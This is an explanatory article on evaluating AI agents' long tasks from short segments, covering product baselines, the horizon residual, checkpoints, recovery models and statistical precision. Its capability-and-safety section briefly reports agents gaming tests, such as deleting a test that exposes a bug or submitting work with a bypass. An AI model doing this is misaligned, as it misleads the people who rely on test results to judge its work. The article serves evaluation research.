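# Can evaluations of AI agents on long tasks be built from short segments?

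## What does it mean to evaluate a long task in segments, and why do it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools, memory and control program that let it act over many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and choosing what to do next based on the output. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by giving them tasks with a checkable result and counting how often they succeed. Agents now take on tasks that would occupy a skilled person for days, and testing them on a whole task of that length is slow and expensive. One alternative is to test the agent on short segments of the task and use the results to estimate how it would do on the whole.

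*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must make four repairs to one program. In a full run, the agent gets the program and all four bug reports and works without interruption until it finishes, gives up or runs out of time. By the third repair, it is working on code that it has already changed twice. Its accumulated state is the changes it has left behind, and its visible history is the part of the record of its messages, actions and outputs that the model can still read.

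To evaluate the same task in segments, the evaluator divides it into four, one per repair, and gives each segment its own starting point and test of success. Segments meet at a boundary, or seam. Peng and colleagues want the boundaries to follow the structure of the work rather than a fixed number of steps, with an acceptance test at the end of each segment. The third segment has to start with the first two repairs already in place, so the evaluator supplies a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the files, environment and conversation. The checkpoint can come from one of the agent's own earlier runs, or the evaluator can build it from a reference solution, in which case it is called a canonical checkpoint. The agent attempts each repair several times from its checkpoint. The evaluator then combines the results into a stitched estimate of how often the agent would complete all four repairs.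 The simplest method is to multiply the four success rates.

The agent has to be the same complete system in the segments and in the full run. Changing only the control program can alter its behaviour a great deal. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran the model GPT-5.5 on very large software tasks under two control programs. The median attempt used 0.40 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) under one and 4.8 million under the other.

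### What makes a task long

Peng and colleagues list five things that people mean by a long task: the minimum number of actions it requires, the number of parts that a tester can check separately, the depth of dependence between those parts, the running time, and the amount of earlier history that the model can see. These often increase together, but not always. Making a hundred independent renames in a codebase is a lot of work with hardly any dependence. A migration that changes a database schema, then the storage layer, then the programming interface, then the client has only four parts, but each depends on the one before. You can't tell which task is longer by counting steps, because one command can change hundreds of files, while a single obscure bug can take dozens of steps.

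Running time depends on the agent as well as the task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 77 command-line tasks with a limit of three hours each. A step took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Hunyuan hy4. Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, but it got through fewer than 80 steps in three hours. Visible history can also grow without any progress. One agent that Desai and colleagues tested made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

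The terms "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" are also easily confused. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "long-horizon" to describe a task, "long-context" to describe a model (how much text it can attend to at once), and "long-term memory" to describe the system around the model (whether information persists from one step or session to another). An agent with a short context can complete a long task if its control program keeps summarising, and a model with a very large context may retain nothing from an earlier session.

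METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses another measure, the time a skilled person needs for the task. This indicates the task's difficulty rather than how long an agent will take, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Searching a ten-million-word text for specific items doesn't count as one long task either, because people could divide up the text. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried".

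This definition makes it harder to evaluate long tasks in segments, because it excludes the work that is easiest to cut up, and cutting a task that METR does call long is likely to lose something. However, METR excludes only work that splits trivially into independent pieces. The schema migration still counts as one task, even though a tester can check its four parts one at a time.

The four repairs could be independent or could build on one another. If the bugs are in unrelated modules, the evaluator has four separate short tasks. But the second bug might show up only after the agent has fixed the first, and the right fix for the third might depend on how the agent fixed the second. In that case, each checkpoint has to supply the knowledge that the agent would have gained from the earlier repairs.

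### Why evaluators want segments

Cost is the plainest reason to evaluate in segments. Li and colleagues estimate from token use and list prices that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task, or about $30,600 for one attempt at each of the 77 tasks. The 15 models averaged $48 per task, and running the cheapest on the whole set cost about $285. Longer time limits raise costs quickly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported a cost of roughly $21 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, with a 90-minute limit. In October, with a three-hour limit and a larger set of tasks, the same model cost $68 per task.

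Li and colleagues report that between 83% and 99% of each model's bill went on tasks that it never solved. Runs also become more expensive as they continue, because the control program sends the growing history back to the model at every step. Li and colleagues attribute 18% of all spending to the first hour, 31% to the second and 51% to the third, although 58% of the solved tasks were solved in the first. A solution that arrived in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 for one in the first. (They assumed no discount for text that the provider had already processed, so the real increase is probably smaller.) A segment that starts from a short history avoids part of this expense, but the saving shrinks if the checkpoint includes the whole earlier conversation, because the evaluator then pays for that conversation again at every step.

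Evaluation costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for testing one agent on eight existing benchmarks. For long AI research tasks, with three runs per task, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports an average of $90 per task with Claude Opus 4.7 and about $4 with the cheapest models. The most expensive example is the benchmark by Desai and colleagues, which has 20 tasks, each estimated to take 40 to 400 hours of expert work. They ran 13 agents five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and a full sweep tens of thousands, and they recommend the benchmark for occasional testing of the strongest systems, not for use during development.

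Most of the runs an evaluator pays for end in failure. Only 192 of the 1,145 runs that Li and colleagues scored passed, and 24 of the 77 tasks were not solved by any model. None of the agents that Desai and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. A small number of failures is hard to interpret, because an agent with a true success rate of 45% has about a one in twenty chance of failing five runs out of five.

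Full runs also produce little evidence about the later parts of a task because, as Peng and colleagues point out, only runs that get through the earlier parts reach them. Suppose the coding agent has an 80% chance of success at each repair and cannot go on after a failure. A hundred full runs then give about 80 attempts at the second repair, 64 at the third and 51 at the fourth. With a 30% chance at each repair, fewer than three runs in a hundred reach the fourth. If the evaluator instead starts each run from a checkpoint just before the fourth repair, all hundred runs attempt it.

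Human comparison times are also scarce for long tasks. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt a task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Few people will attempt a week-long task for this purpose. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only five of the 31 with measured times, while the rest have estimates.

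Those times feed into an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Timing one of the four repairs is easier than timing all four, but a person who starts at the third lacks whatever they would have learned from the first two.

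Evaluations of long tasks are also slow. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in total. These could in theory finish in a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people must review the runs that look like cheating. In May, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon. Developers who want to test every change to an agent face both delay and expense. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a common set of coding tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Segments reduce part of the delay, since four of them can run at the same time, but people still have to fix the infrastructure and review the suspicious runs.

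Evaluators also use segments to find out why an agent fails on a long task. Peng and colleagues distinguish deployment benchmarks, which measure whether the complete system works under realistic conditions, from diagnostic benchmarks, which help explain why it fails. If the agent does well on each repair alone but badly on all four together, that suggests something goes wrong during the long run and helps show where to look. This use of segments saves nothing, because the comparison requires the full runs as well.

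### Partial credit and extrapolation

People confuse two other practices with stitching because they resemble it. One is partial credit inside a full run. The coding agent attempts all four repairs in one run, completes three, and gets 0.75 instead of the zero a pass/fail test would give. Li and colleagues grade this way and also score each run every 30 minutes. On 30 tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of the program's behaviour, the average score was 0.221 under pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. They call the points at which they score a run "checkpoints", but no agent starts afresh from them.

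Partial credit gives the evaluator more information from each run, but the run costs as much as before. The score is not a probability, so an average of 0.653 does not mean that the agents would finish 65% of the tasks. The advantage of partial credit over separate segments is that the agent is always building on its own work, so the score can fall when the agent spoils something. A separate test of the first repair would miss any damage that the third repair later did to it. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, most of them in games and puzzles.

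The other practice is to extrapolate from short tasks to different, longer ones, as METR does with its time horizons. METR fits a curve of success against human working time over a large collection of unrelated tasks, and uses it to predict success on a task of any length. For the coding agent, the evaluator would test it on bug fixes in other programs, estimate how long a person would need for the four repairs together, and read the chance of success off the curve, without testing the agent on any of the four. This prediction assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length in the way the curve describes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that assumption. Over METR's 228 tasks, moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Stitching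 avoids the assumption because the agent attempts the parts of the actual task, but it needs a different assumption about what happens when those parts follow each other in a single run.

### Capability and safety

An evaluator may want to measure capability, meaning whether the agent will finish the task, or safety, meaning whether it will do harm along the way. The answers can differ for the same run. For example, an agent can appear to complete all four repairs but have handled the third by deleting the test that exposed the bug. Desai and colleagues found at least one move towards gaming the tests in 13.8% of their runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained a clear bypass. Their defences caught every bypass the audit identified, but the researchers treat these rates as lower bounds because the audit could not detect tricks that left no trace.

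Segments must also provide different evidence for capability and for safety. The agent has to get all four repairs right to finish the task, so success on each one separately is at least some evidence that it can. The evaluator still has to find out whether those successes predict how often the agent completes all four in one run. For safety, a single action can cause harm, and the agent may take it at the boundary between two segments, or in circumstances that arise only after hours of its own work and that no checkpoint reproduces. The evaluator therefore has to establish whether good conduct on each repair gives any assurance about a long run that nobody has tested in full.

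## How is a prediction for the whole task computed from its segments?

Suppose the four repairs come in a fixed order and the coding agent has to pass every one of them, so that a failure at any repair ends the run. Write S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ for success at each. The chance that a full run succeeds is

P(S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃),

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability. It holds however strongly the repairs depend on one another, because each factor is the success rate among runs that have already passed everything before. Of the hundred runs at 80% per repair in the earlier example, about 41 finish all four, and the factors are 80/100, 64/80, 51/64 and 41/51. Multiply them and everything cancels except 41/100.

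The chain rule alone doesn't predict success on the whole task. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 105 command-line tasks, most with six segments that the agent receives one at a time in the same session. Among runs that reached a segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74% (both geometric means). Over six segments, those rates become 47% and 16%. This shows how small differences compound, but it isn't a forecast, because the segment rates and the final rates come from the same runs.

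The forecast begins when the evaluator takes the factors from somewhere else. Peng and colleagues write qᵢ for the agent's chance of passing segment i from a checkpoint in which the earlier segments are already complete, and rᵢ for its chance of passing the same segment in a full run that has got that far. Full runs succeed at the rate r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄. The evaluator doesn't know these numbers before doing the full runs, and substitutes the ones from the checkpoints:

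P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄.

This is the product baseline. With a success rate of 0.8 at each of the four repairs, it gives 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for the whole task. Its only assumption is that the substitution is reasonable, which depends mostly on how the evaluator builds the checkpoints.

If every segment has the same success rate p, the baseline for n segments is pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

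### The horizon residual

Suppose the agent completes all four repairs in only 10% of full runs, rather than the predicted 41%. Peng and colleagues measure this mismatch with the horizon residual, which is the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by observed success. In this example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so full runs succeed about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means that the prediction was right, and a negative residual means that full runs succeeded more often than predicted. The residual needs to be reported with both success rates, because a prediction of 4% and a result of 1% give almost the same residual as 41% and 10%.

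Both rates are products over the same segments, so taking the logarithm makes the residual a simple sum with one term, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), for each segment. Peng and colleagues give 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 as possible terms for the four repairs, and the full-run rates below follow from those.

| Repair | Success from checkpoint | Success in full runs that reach it | Term in the residual | Full runs that reach it, out of 100 |
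|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 100 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 65 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 32 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 14 |
| All four | 41% | 10% | 1.4 | |

The third repair has the largest term, so an evaluator would probably investigate it first, but the problem may have started earlier. Suppose the second repair left some dates in the database in the wrong format, and its acceptance test didn't check them. The agent would pass the second repair and then fail the third, which depends on those dates, and the whole loss would appear in the table under the third repair.

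Delays like this seem to be common. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the new analysis placed the origin earlier in 37 of those. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often an early fault does no harm, but they are still a reason to check the segments before the one with the largest term.

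The rates in the third column should also be read with care because each includes only the runs that got that far. Only 14 of 100 runs reach the fourth repair, and if the benchmark contains many tasks, those 14 will come disproportionately from the easy ones. Liu and Qian (2026) faced this problem in *Reach or Solve?* when comparing two versions of an agent on simulated household tasks. One was trained on demonstrations, and the other was trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for success. They split final success into the rate at which an agent reaches a state two actions from the goal and the rate at which it finishes from there. The second version reached such a state about six times as often. Comparing the finishing rates directly would have scored each version on states selected by its own earlier actions, so they copied the states and had both versions continue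 from the same ones.

Leaving out the condition altogether is worse. If the evaluator divides successes at the fourth repair by all 100 runs, every failure at the first repair looks like a weakness at the fourth. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to reuse earlier results poorly largely because it had failed to obtain them.

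### Why success falls with length

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's success on tasks in a simulated physical environment fell from 92.6% on the shortest version to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as the researchers extended the tasks. Peng and colleagues point out that a decline like this can have three different causes.

The agent may fail more often on a longer task because it has more chances to fail. If it passes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it finishes all four 41% of the time, even though no repair is harder than it would be alone. Or the longer task may contain harder parts. If the third and fourth repairs are obscure enough that the agent passes each only 60% of the time from a perfect checkpoint, the product of the four pass rates falls to 23%, and the extra loss is due to the harder repairs rather than the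 length of the run. Finally, the agent's own earlier work may make later parts harder, by leaving a mess in the files or filling the visible history with irrelevant output. In that case, the agent passes the third repair 80% of the time from a clean checkpoint but only 44% of the time in the middle of a full run.

A stitched estimate can separate the last of these from the other two if the evaluator has measured every segment of the actual task. The product of the segments' success rates then already accounts for the number of segments and the difficulty of each, so the residual is the difference between starting at a checkpoint and arriving there. If the evaluator instead takes a typical success rate from other short tasks and raises it to the fourth power, the residual also includes any extra difficulty in the later repairs.

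Even when every segment has been measured, a positive residual can have causes other than earlier work hurting later segments. The separate segments may have had more time or tokens in total than the full run, or the checkpoints may have revealed where the bug was. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the residual as a reason for further experiments, such as running the task again with the history cleared at each segment boundary. If clearing the history shrinks the residual, that is more direct evidence of the history's effect than another curve of success against length.

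### Averaging before multiplying

Multiplying average segment success rates can give a prediction that is far too low when a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has four segments, and the agent passes every segment on half of the tasks but only 60% of segments on the other half. Its average segment success rate is 80%, so its predicted success rate on whole tasks is 0.8⁴, or 41%. But it completes all of the easy tasks and 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the hard ones, so its true success rate is about 56%.

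The error grows with the number of segments. At 20 segments, multiplying the average gives 1%, while the true rate is still 50%, because the agent never fails on an easy task. An evaluator who didn't notice the error would report that the agent does far better in long runs than predicted from its segments. The same error can also hide cases where the agent does worse in full runs than it should. If the agent succeeded in 41% of full runs on the four-segment tasks, multiplying the average would give a residual of zero, while the correct prediction of 56% gives a residual of 0.32.

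The product of the segments' average success rates is too low because an agent that succeeds on one segment of a task is more likely to succeed on the others. If tasks with an easy first segment instead had a hard second one, the product would be too high. For example, if the success rates on the two segments were 1.0 and 0.6 for half of the tasks and 0.6 and 1.0 for the rest, the true success rate would be 60% and the product of the averages would be 64%. In practice, an agent that completes one part of a program will probably complete the next, so the product is more likely to be too low than too high.

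Peng and colleagues' remedy is to multiply within each task and average the products afterwards, giving each task the same weight as in the full runs. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, did this with chains of up to 20 requests to simulated web services. Their 19 models passed 92.9% of the subtasks when each stood alone, and 0.929 to the twentieth power is 23%. Multiplying separately for each model and each simulated service environment, they predicted 41.4%. (The second figure covers only nine of the thirteen environments, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.)

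Estimating success rates within each task leaves fewer runs for each estimate. This doesn't bias the prediction if the evaluator estimates each segment's rate from its own runs, because independent errors don't raise or lower the product on average. But the prediction is too high on average if the evaluator assumes that all the segments have the same rate, estimates it once and raises it to the power of the number of segments. With five runs and a true rate of 0.8, the average prediction for a four-segment task is 52%, while the correct figure is 41%. This happens because an estimate that is too high raises the prediction more than an equally low one reduces it.

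### Recovery, retries and branches

The calculations so far assume that every failure ends the run, but a real agent often notices that something is wrong and goes back. If it notices and fixes half of its failures, each repair succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time, and all four succeed 66% of the time. The product baseline still predicts 41%, so the residual is about −0.47. A residual near zero can therefore hide two large effects that cancel out, where the agent's earlier work makes later repairs harder but going back to fix failures makes up for it.

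The product of the segments' success rates misses only recoveries that cross a segment boundary, as when the agent discovers during the third repair that the first was wrong and corrects it. When the segments are tested separately, the first repair has already been scored as a failure by then. If the agent breaks something during the second repair and fixes it before submitting, that segment's success rate already includes the recovery.

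Measured recovery rates depend heavily on which errors are counted. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents correct a substantial share of their errors without help, in a median of two steps, though some recoveries took as many as 78. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gave agents their own failed states from long office-style workflows. GPT 5.5 recovered 21.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 23.7%. High-level mistakes in these workflows stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the last step. Quick recoveries would mostly happen within a segment, while hidden mistakes carry over into later segments, so the second paper's recovery rates are probably closer to what a stitched estimate needs. A recovery rate of 22% would raise the four-repair prediction to 51%, still well short of 66%. The 22% rate may be too low, because states from failed runs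 exclude mistakes the agent had already corrected.

A transition model explicitly accounts for recovery. The evaluator lists the conditions a run can be in at each segment boundary and estimates the chance of moving from each condition to each of the others. Wang and colleagues use three conditions: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. For the four repairs, suppose a failed repair leaves the program damaged but doesn't end the run. During each later repair, the agent has a 50% chance of fixing everything, including the earlier damage, and a 20% chance of making the program unrecoverable.

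| Before the repair | Clean afterwards | Damaged afterwards | Failed for good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Failed for good | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first repair, 80% of runs are clean and 20% are damaged. After the second, the clean share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. The same calculation gives 67% clean after the fourth repair, with 20% damaged and 13% failed for good. If the chance of recovery is 20% instead of 50%, and the other 30 percentage points are added to the chance of staying damaged, 54% of runs end clean. With no recovery, 41% end clean, which matches the product baseline, so that baseline is a special case of this model.

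Recovery matters more in longer runs. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an agent makes an error at 3% of steps, which puts it in a contaminated state where each step has a 5% chance of ending the run. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. A 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step raises the survival rate to about 60%.

The table needs extra rows when the agent can complete a segment in different ways. Suppose the agent can fix the second bug with a quick patch or a proper rewrite, and both pass the test. The agent chooses the patch three times out of four. The third repair succeeds 70% of the time after a patch and 90% after a rewrite, or 75% overall. If the reference solution contains the rewrite, testing from a canonical checkpoint gives 90% for the third repair. If the other three repairs each succeed 80% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole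 task is 46%, but the correct figure is 38%. To get the correct figure, the evaluator has to test the third repair from both kinds of checkpoint and know how often the agent produces each.

Retries raise a different difficulty, because the second attempt may not have the same chance as the first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examined a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent with the same chance each time, three would solve 98.6%. Yang suggests that the failed attempt stays in the visible history and spoils the next one. With a first-attempt success rate of p₀ and a later rate of p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

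p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹],

and a p₁ of 11.3% reproduces the 81.2%. The fit is no evidence for the explanation, though, since Yang calculated p₁ from that same 81.2%. Averaging over unequal tasks would produce the gap just as well, because the issues left after the first attempt are mostly the hard ones. Yang reports that two other agents, which began each retry afresh, solved 49.5% and 44.1% of their tasks within five attempts, against predictions of 86.7% and 79.0%. They had no failed attempt in their history to blame. Averaging first makes retries look better than they are, whereas it usually makes a chain of segments look worse.

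The agent also needs a way to know when to retry. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a process that checks each result and keeps the first one to pass. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and a share α of the results it accepts are wrong, then the process accepts a correct result within R attempts with probability (1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α). Allowing more attempts lowers the chance that every result is rejected, but not the share of accepted results that are wrong. If that share is 5%, the agent will get four segments right at most 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time, however many retries it has.

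All of these models assume that the listed conditions contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, "damaged" may be too coarse a label if a corrupted database is much harder to repair than a broken import. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks this assumption by grouping the steps in an agent's records into states, estimating the transitions between them, and testing whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve the predictions. It also compares the predicted and actual distributions of time to success. On held-out records from seven controlled test systems, predicted reliability was always within about 5 percentage points of actual reliability. The method has not yet been tested on raw records from standard coding benchmarks, where deciding what counts as the same state is likely to be harder.

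### How precise is the residual?

Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the estimated residual. If the evaluator makes mᵢ runs from checkpoint i and m₀ full runs, all independent, it is

Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P),

where P is the success rate in full runs. Take the four repairs again, with 100 runs from each checkpoint and 100 full runs. The four segments contribute 0.01 between them and the full runs contribute 0.09. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.32, which puts the residual of 1.41 somewhere between 0.8 and 2.0. So full runs succeed between 2.2 and 7.6 times less often than predicted. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, and buying more segment runs would hardly reduce it.

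With a success rate of 1% in full runs, the same 100 runs contribute 0.99 to the variance. The standard error is then about 1, and the ratio of predicted to observed success could be seven times larger or smaller than the estimate. There is also a 37% chance that none of the runs succeeds, which makes the residual infinite. The full runs' share of the standard error depends mainly on the number of successes, so reducing it to 0.2 takes 225 full runs at a 10% success rate and 2,475 at 1%. At the average of $48 per attempt that Li and colleagues reported for their command-line tasks, those runs would cost about $11,000 and $119,000, respectively.

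When no full run succeeds, evaluators sometimes add a small amount to the counts of successes and failures, but the residual then depends on the amount added. If the prediction is 41% and all 50 full runs fail, adding half a success and half a failure gives a residual of 3.7, while adding one of each gives 3.1. Peng and colleagues ask evaluators to fix such rules in advance. An upper limit on the success rate is more informative here. After 50 failures in a row, the true success rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, so the residual is at least 1.9.

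Such limits don't help when the prediction is close to zero. Twenty segments with a 70% success rate each give a predicted success rate of 0.08% for the whole task. A hundred full runs would almost certainly all fail whether that prediction was exactly right or a hundred times too high.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on the same task usually aren't. Peng and colleagues warn that shared tasks and checkpoints make the true variance larger than the formula gives. This is true when the segment estimates rise and fall together. But an error shared by a task's segment results and full-run results partly cancels, because the residual is a difference between two logarithms. The method they recommend handles both cases. It draws whole tasks at random, with all their segment runs and full runs, recomputes the residual, and repeats this many times to see how much the residual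 varies.

Wan and colleagues had 55 runs per model on their longest chains, but these were five attempts in each of eleven environments, so treating them as independent would have made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the uncertainty about each task's success rate, which shrinks with more runs per task, from the variation between tasks, which doesn't. In its example of 20 tasks with 100 runs each and success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the runs contribute about 0.9 percentage points to the standard error of the average success rate, and the choice of tasks contributes about 6.5.

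## When would a stitched estimate be exactly right?

The product baseline is exactly right when the agent's chance of passing each segment from its checkpoint equals its chance of passing that segment in a full run that reaches it. Errors in different segments could also cancel out, but an evaluator can't rely on that. The safe way to make the two chances equal is to start the agent on each segment from the states it would itself reach in full runs, in the same proportions, and with the same visible history, information, tools and remaining budget.

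The tests must also be designed so that passing every segment means completing the task and failing any segment means failing it. If the evaluator builds the checkpoints instead of taking them from the agent's own runs, each test must also check for everything that later segments need. Otherwise the agent can pass a segment but end it in a worse state than the next checkpoint provides.

The relevant state includes things that aren't in the files, such as how the agent has understood its instructions. Suppose an agent reads the overall instructions correctly in one run out of ten, and then passes every segment. In the other nine it misreads them and fails every segment. If it reads the instructions afresh at each of two checkpoints, it passes each segment 10% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1%. Full runs succeed 10% of the time, because the agent reads the instructions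 once and uses that reading in both segments. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with this structure to show that correct average rates are not enough when attempts share a hidden cause. Starting the second segment from a checkpoint saved from a run that had passed the first, with its history intact, would avoid the error.

### What a canonical checkpoint changes

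A canonical checkpoint can break every one of these conditions. Most obviously, it can change the code. The agent's fix for the second bug may differ from the one in the reference solution, as in the earlier example of the quick patch and the proper rewrite. The evaluator then tests the third repair in a program that the agent might never produce. Peng and colleagues warn that success rates measured this way may describe segments that cannot follow one another in any real run. The estimate can be too high or too low, since the reference code is probably cleaner than the agent's own but is also unfamiliar to the agent.

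The history also differs. A canonical checkpoint comes with an empty history or one the evaluator wrote, whereas the history in a full run includes what the agent has tried and a lot of stale output. The agent may also have built things that a reference solution usually lacks, such as a script that reproduces the bugs or a test server that is still running.

Checkpoints often also reveal information. To start the agent on the third repair, the evaluator has to tell it what to do, which may reveal that the earlier repairs are finished and where the next bug is. Peng and colleagues point out that the same change to a program can be easy when a failing test shows where the problem is, but hard when feedback comes only at the final integration.

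An exact estimate has to reproduce how the time remaining at the start of each segment varies from run to run, along with the files and the history. If the full run has a limit of three hours, giving each of the four segments three hours allows up to twelve in total. Giving each segment 45 minutes is also wrong, because an agent that finishes the first three repairs in 20 minutes each has two hours left for the fourth.

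### Passing the test and leaving an unusable state

A robot can complete one segment successfully in a way that makes the next one impossible. In *DROM* (2026), a robot passes the test for picking up a bottle if it inserts one finger of its gripper fully into the handle without a collision and lifts the bottle by at least 10 cm. That is enough to fetch the bottle, but not always to pour from it. The pouring routine in *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) uses the way the gripper is holding the bottle to calculate where the bottle's mouth should go, then tilts the bottle. A grasp that leaves the wrist no room to turn would pass the pick-up test but make pouring impossible. Recovering from a mistake can cause the same problem. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a robot may regain its grip on an object in an orientation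 that prevents it from placing the object later.

Suppose the robot passes the pickup test 90% of the time, but a third of those grasps make pouring impossible. Pouring succeeds 90% of the time from the rest. If the evaluator tests pouring from a canonical grasp, the stitched estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but the robot succeeds in only 54% of full runs. Starting the pouring segment from the robot's own successful pickups would correct the estimate. Pouring would then succeed 60% of the time, and 0.9 × 0.6 is 54%. A stricter pickup test that fails any grasp unsuitable for pouring would also correct it. The robot would pass that test 60% of the time, and 0.6 × 0.9 is 54%.

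A stricter test requires the evaluator to know in advance what later segments will need, which is difficult in software. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of software issues, but none of the submissions METR reviewed by hand could be merged as is. That model is old, and a later repair may not need everything a maintainer wants, so the result probably overstates the problem for stitching.

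Tests can also give the wrong verdict on the segment itself. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests that people wrote for a benchmark, and 32.4% of the verdicts from tests inherited from pull requests (changes that developers proposed to a project).

### Restarting from states actually reached

Researchers who simulate rare events use a method called multilevel splitting, which dates back to the 1950s and starts each segment from the right mix of states. They use it when an event is too rare for them to measure its probability by running a simulation repeatedly and counting. The method divides the route to the event into levels. The chain rule then turns the small probability into a product of larger ones, one for each level (Bréhier, 2015, *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*). The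 runs at each level start from states that earlier runs have reached. In the version that *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) describes, each run starts at the exact point where an earlier run entered the level.

To apply this to the coding agent, the evaluator would run it many times on the first repair and save the complete state of every run that passed. Runs on the second repair would start from those saved states, and so on. If completing the task means passing every repair, multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate with no systematic error.

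Take an idealised task with three levels, where the agent has a 0.1 chance of passing each one, whichever of its own states it starts from. Its chance of passing all three is 0.001. Suppose the evaluator wants a relative error of 10%, meaning a standard error of 0.0001. With n full runs, the square of the relative error is (1 − 0.001)/(0.001n), which equals 0.01 when n is about 100,000. With m runs at each level, it is approximately

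3 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1m) = 27/m,

so 2,700 runs per level are enough. About 270 of the first 2,700 pass, and the evaluator starts the next 2,700 from those, roughly ten from each.

Splitting therefore takes 8,100 segment runs. If direct runs stop as soon as they fail, 90% of the 100,000 end at the first level, and together they attempt about 111,000 segments. Assuming that all segments take the same amount of compute, the direct runs then use about 14 times as much compute as splitting. If failed runs continue to the end, the direct runs use 37 times as much.

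The number of runs saved depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread across the levels. For a given number of levels, the estimate is most precise when the agent is equally likely to pass each one. If the agent has a 0.001 chance of passing one level and always passes the other two, the evaluator needs 100,000 runs at the hard level and saves almost none.

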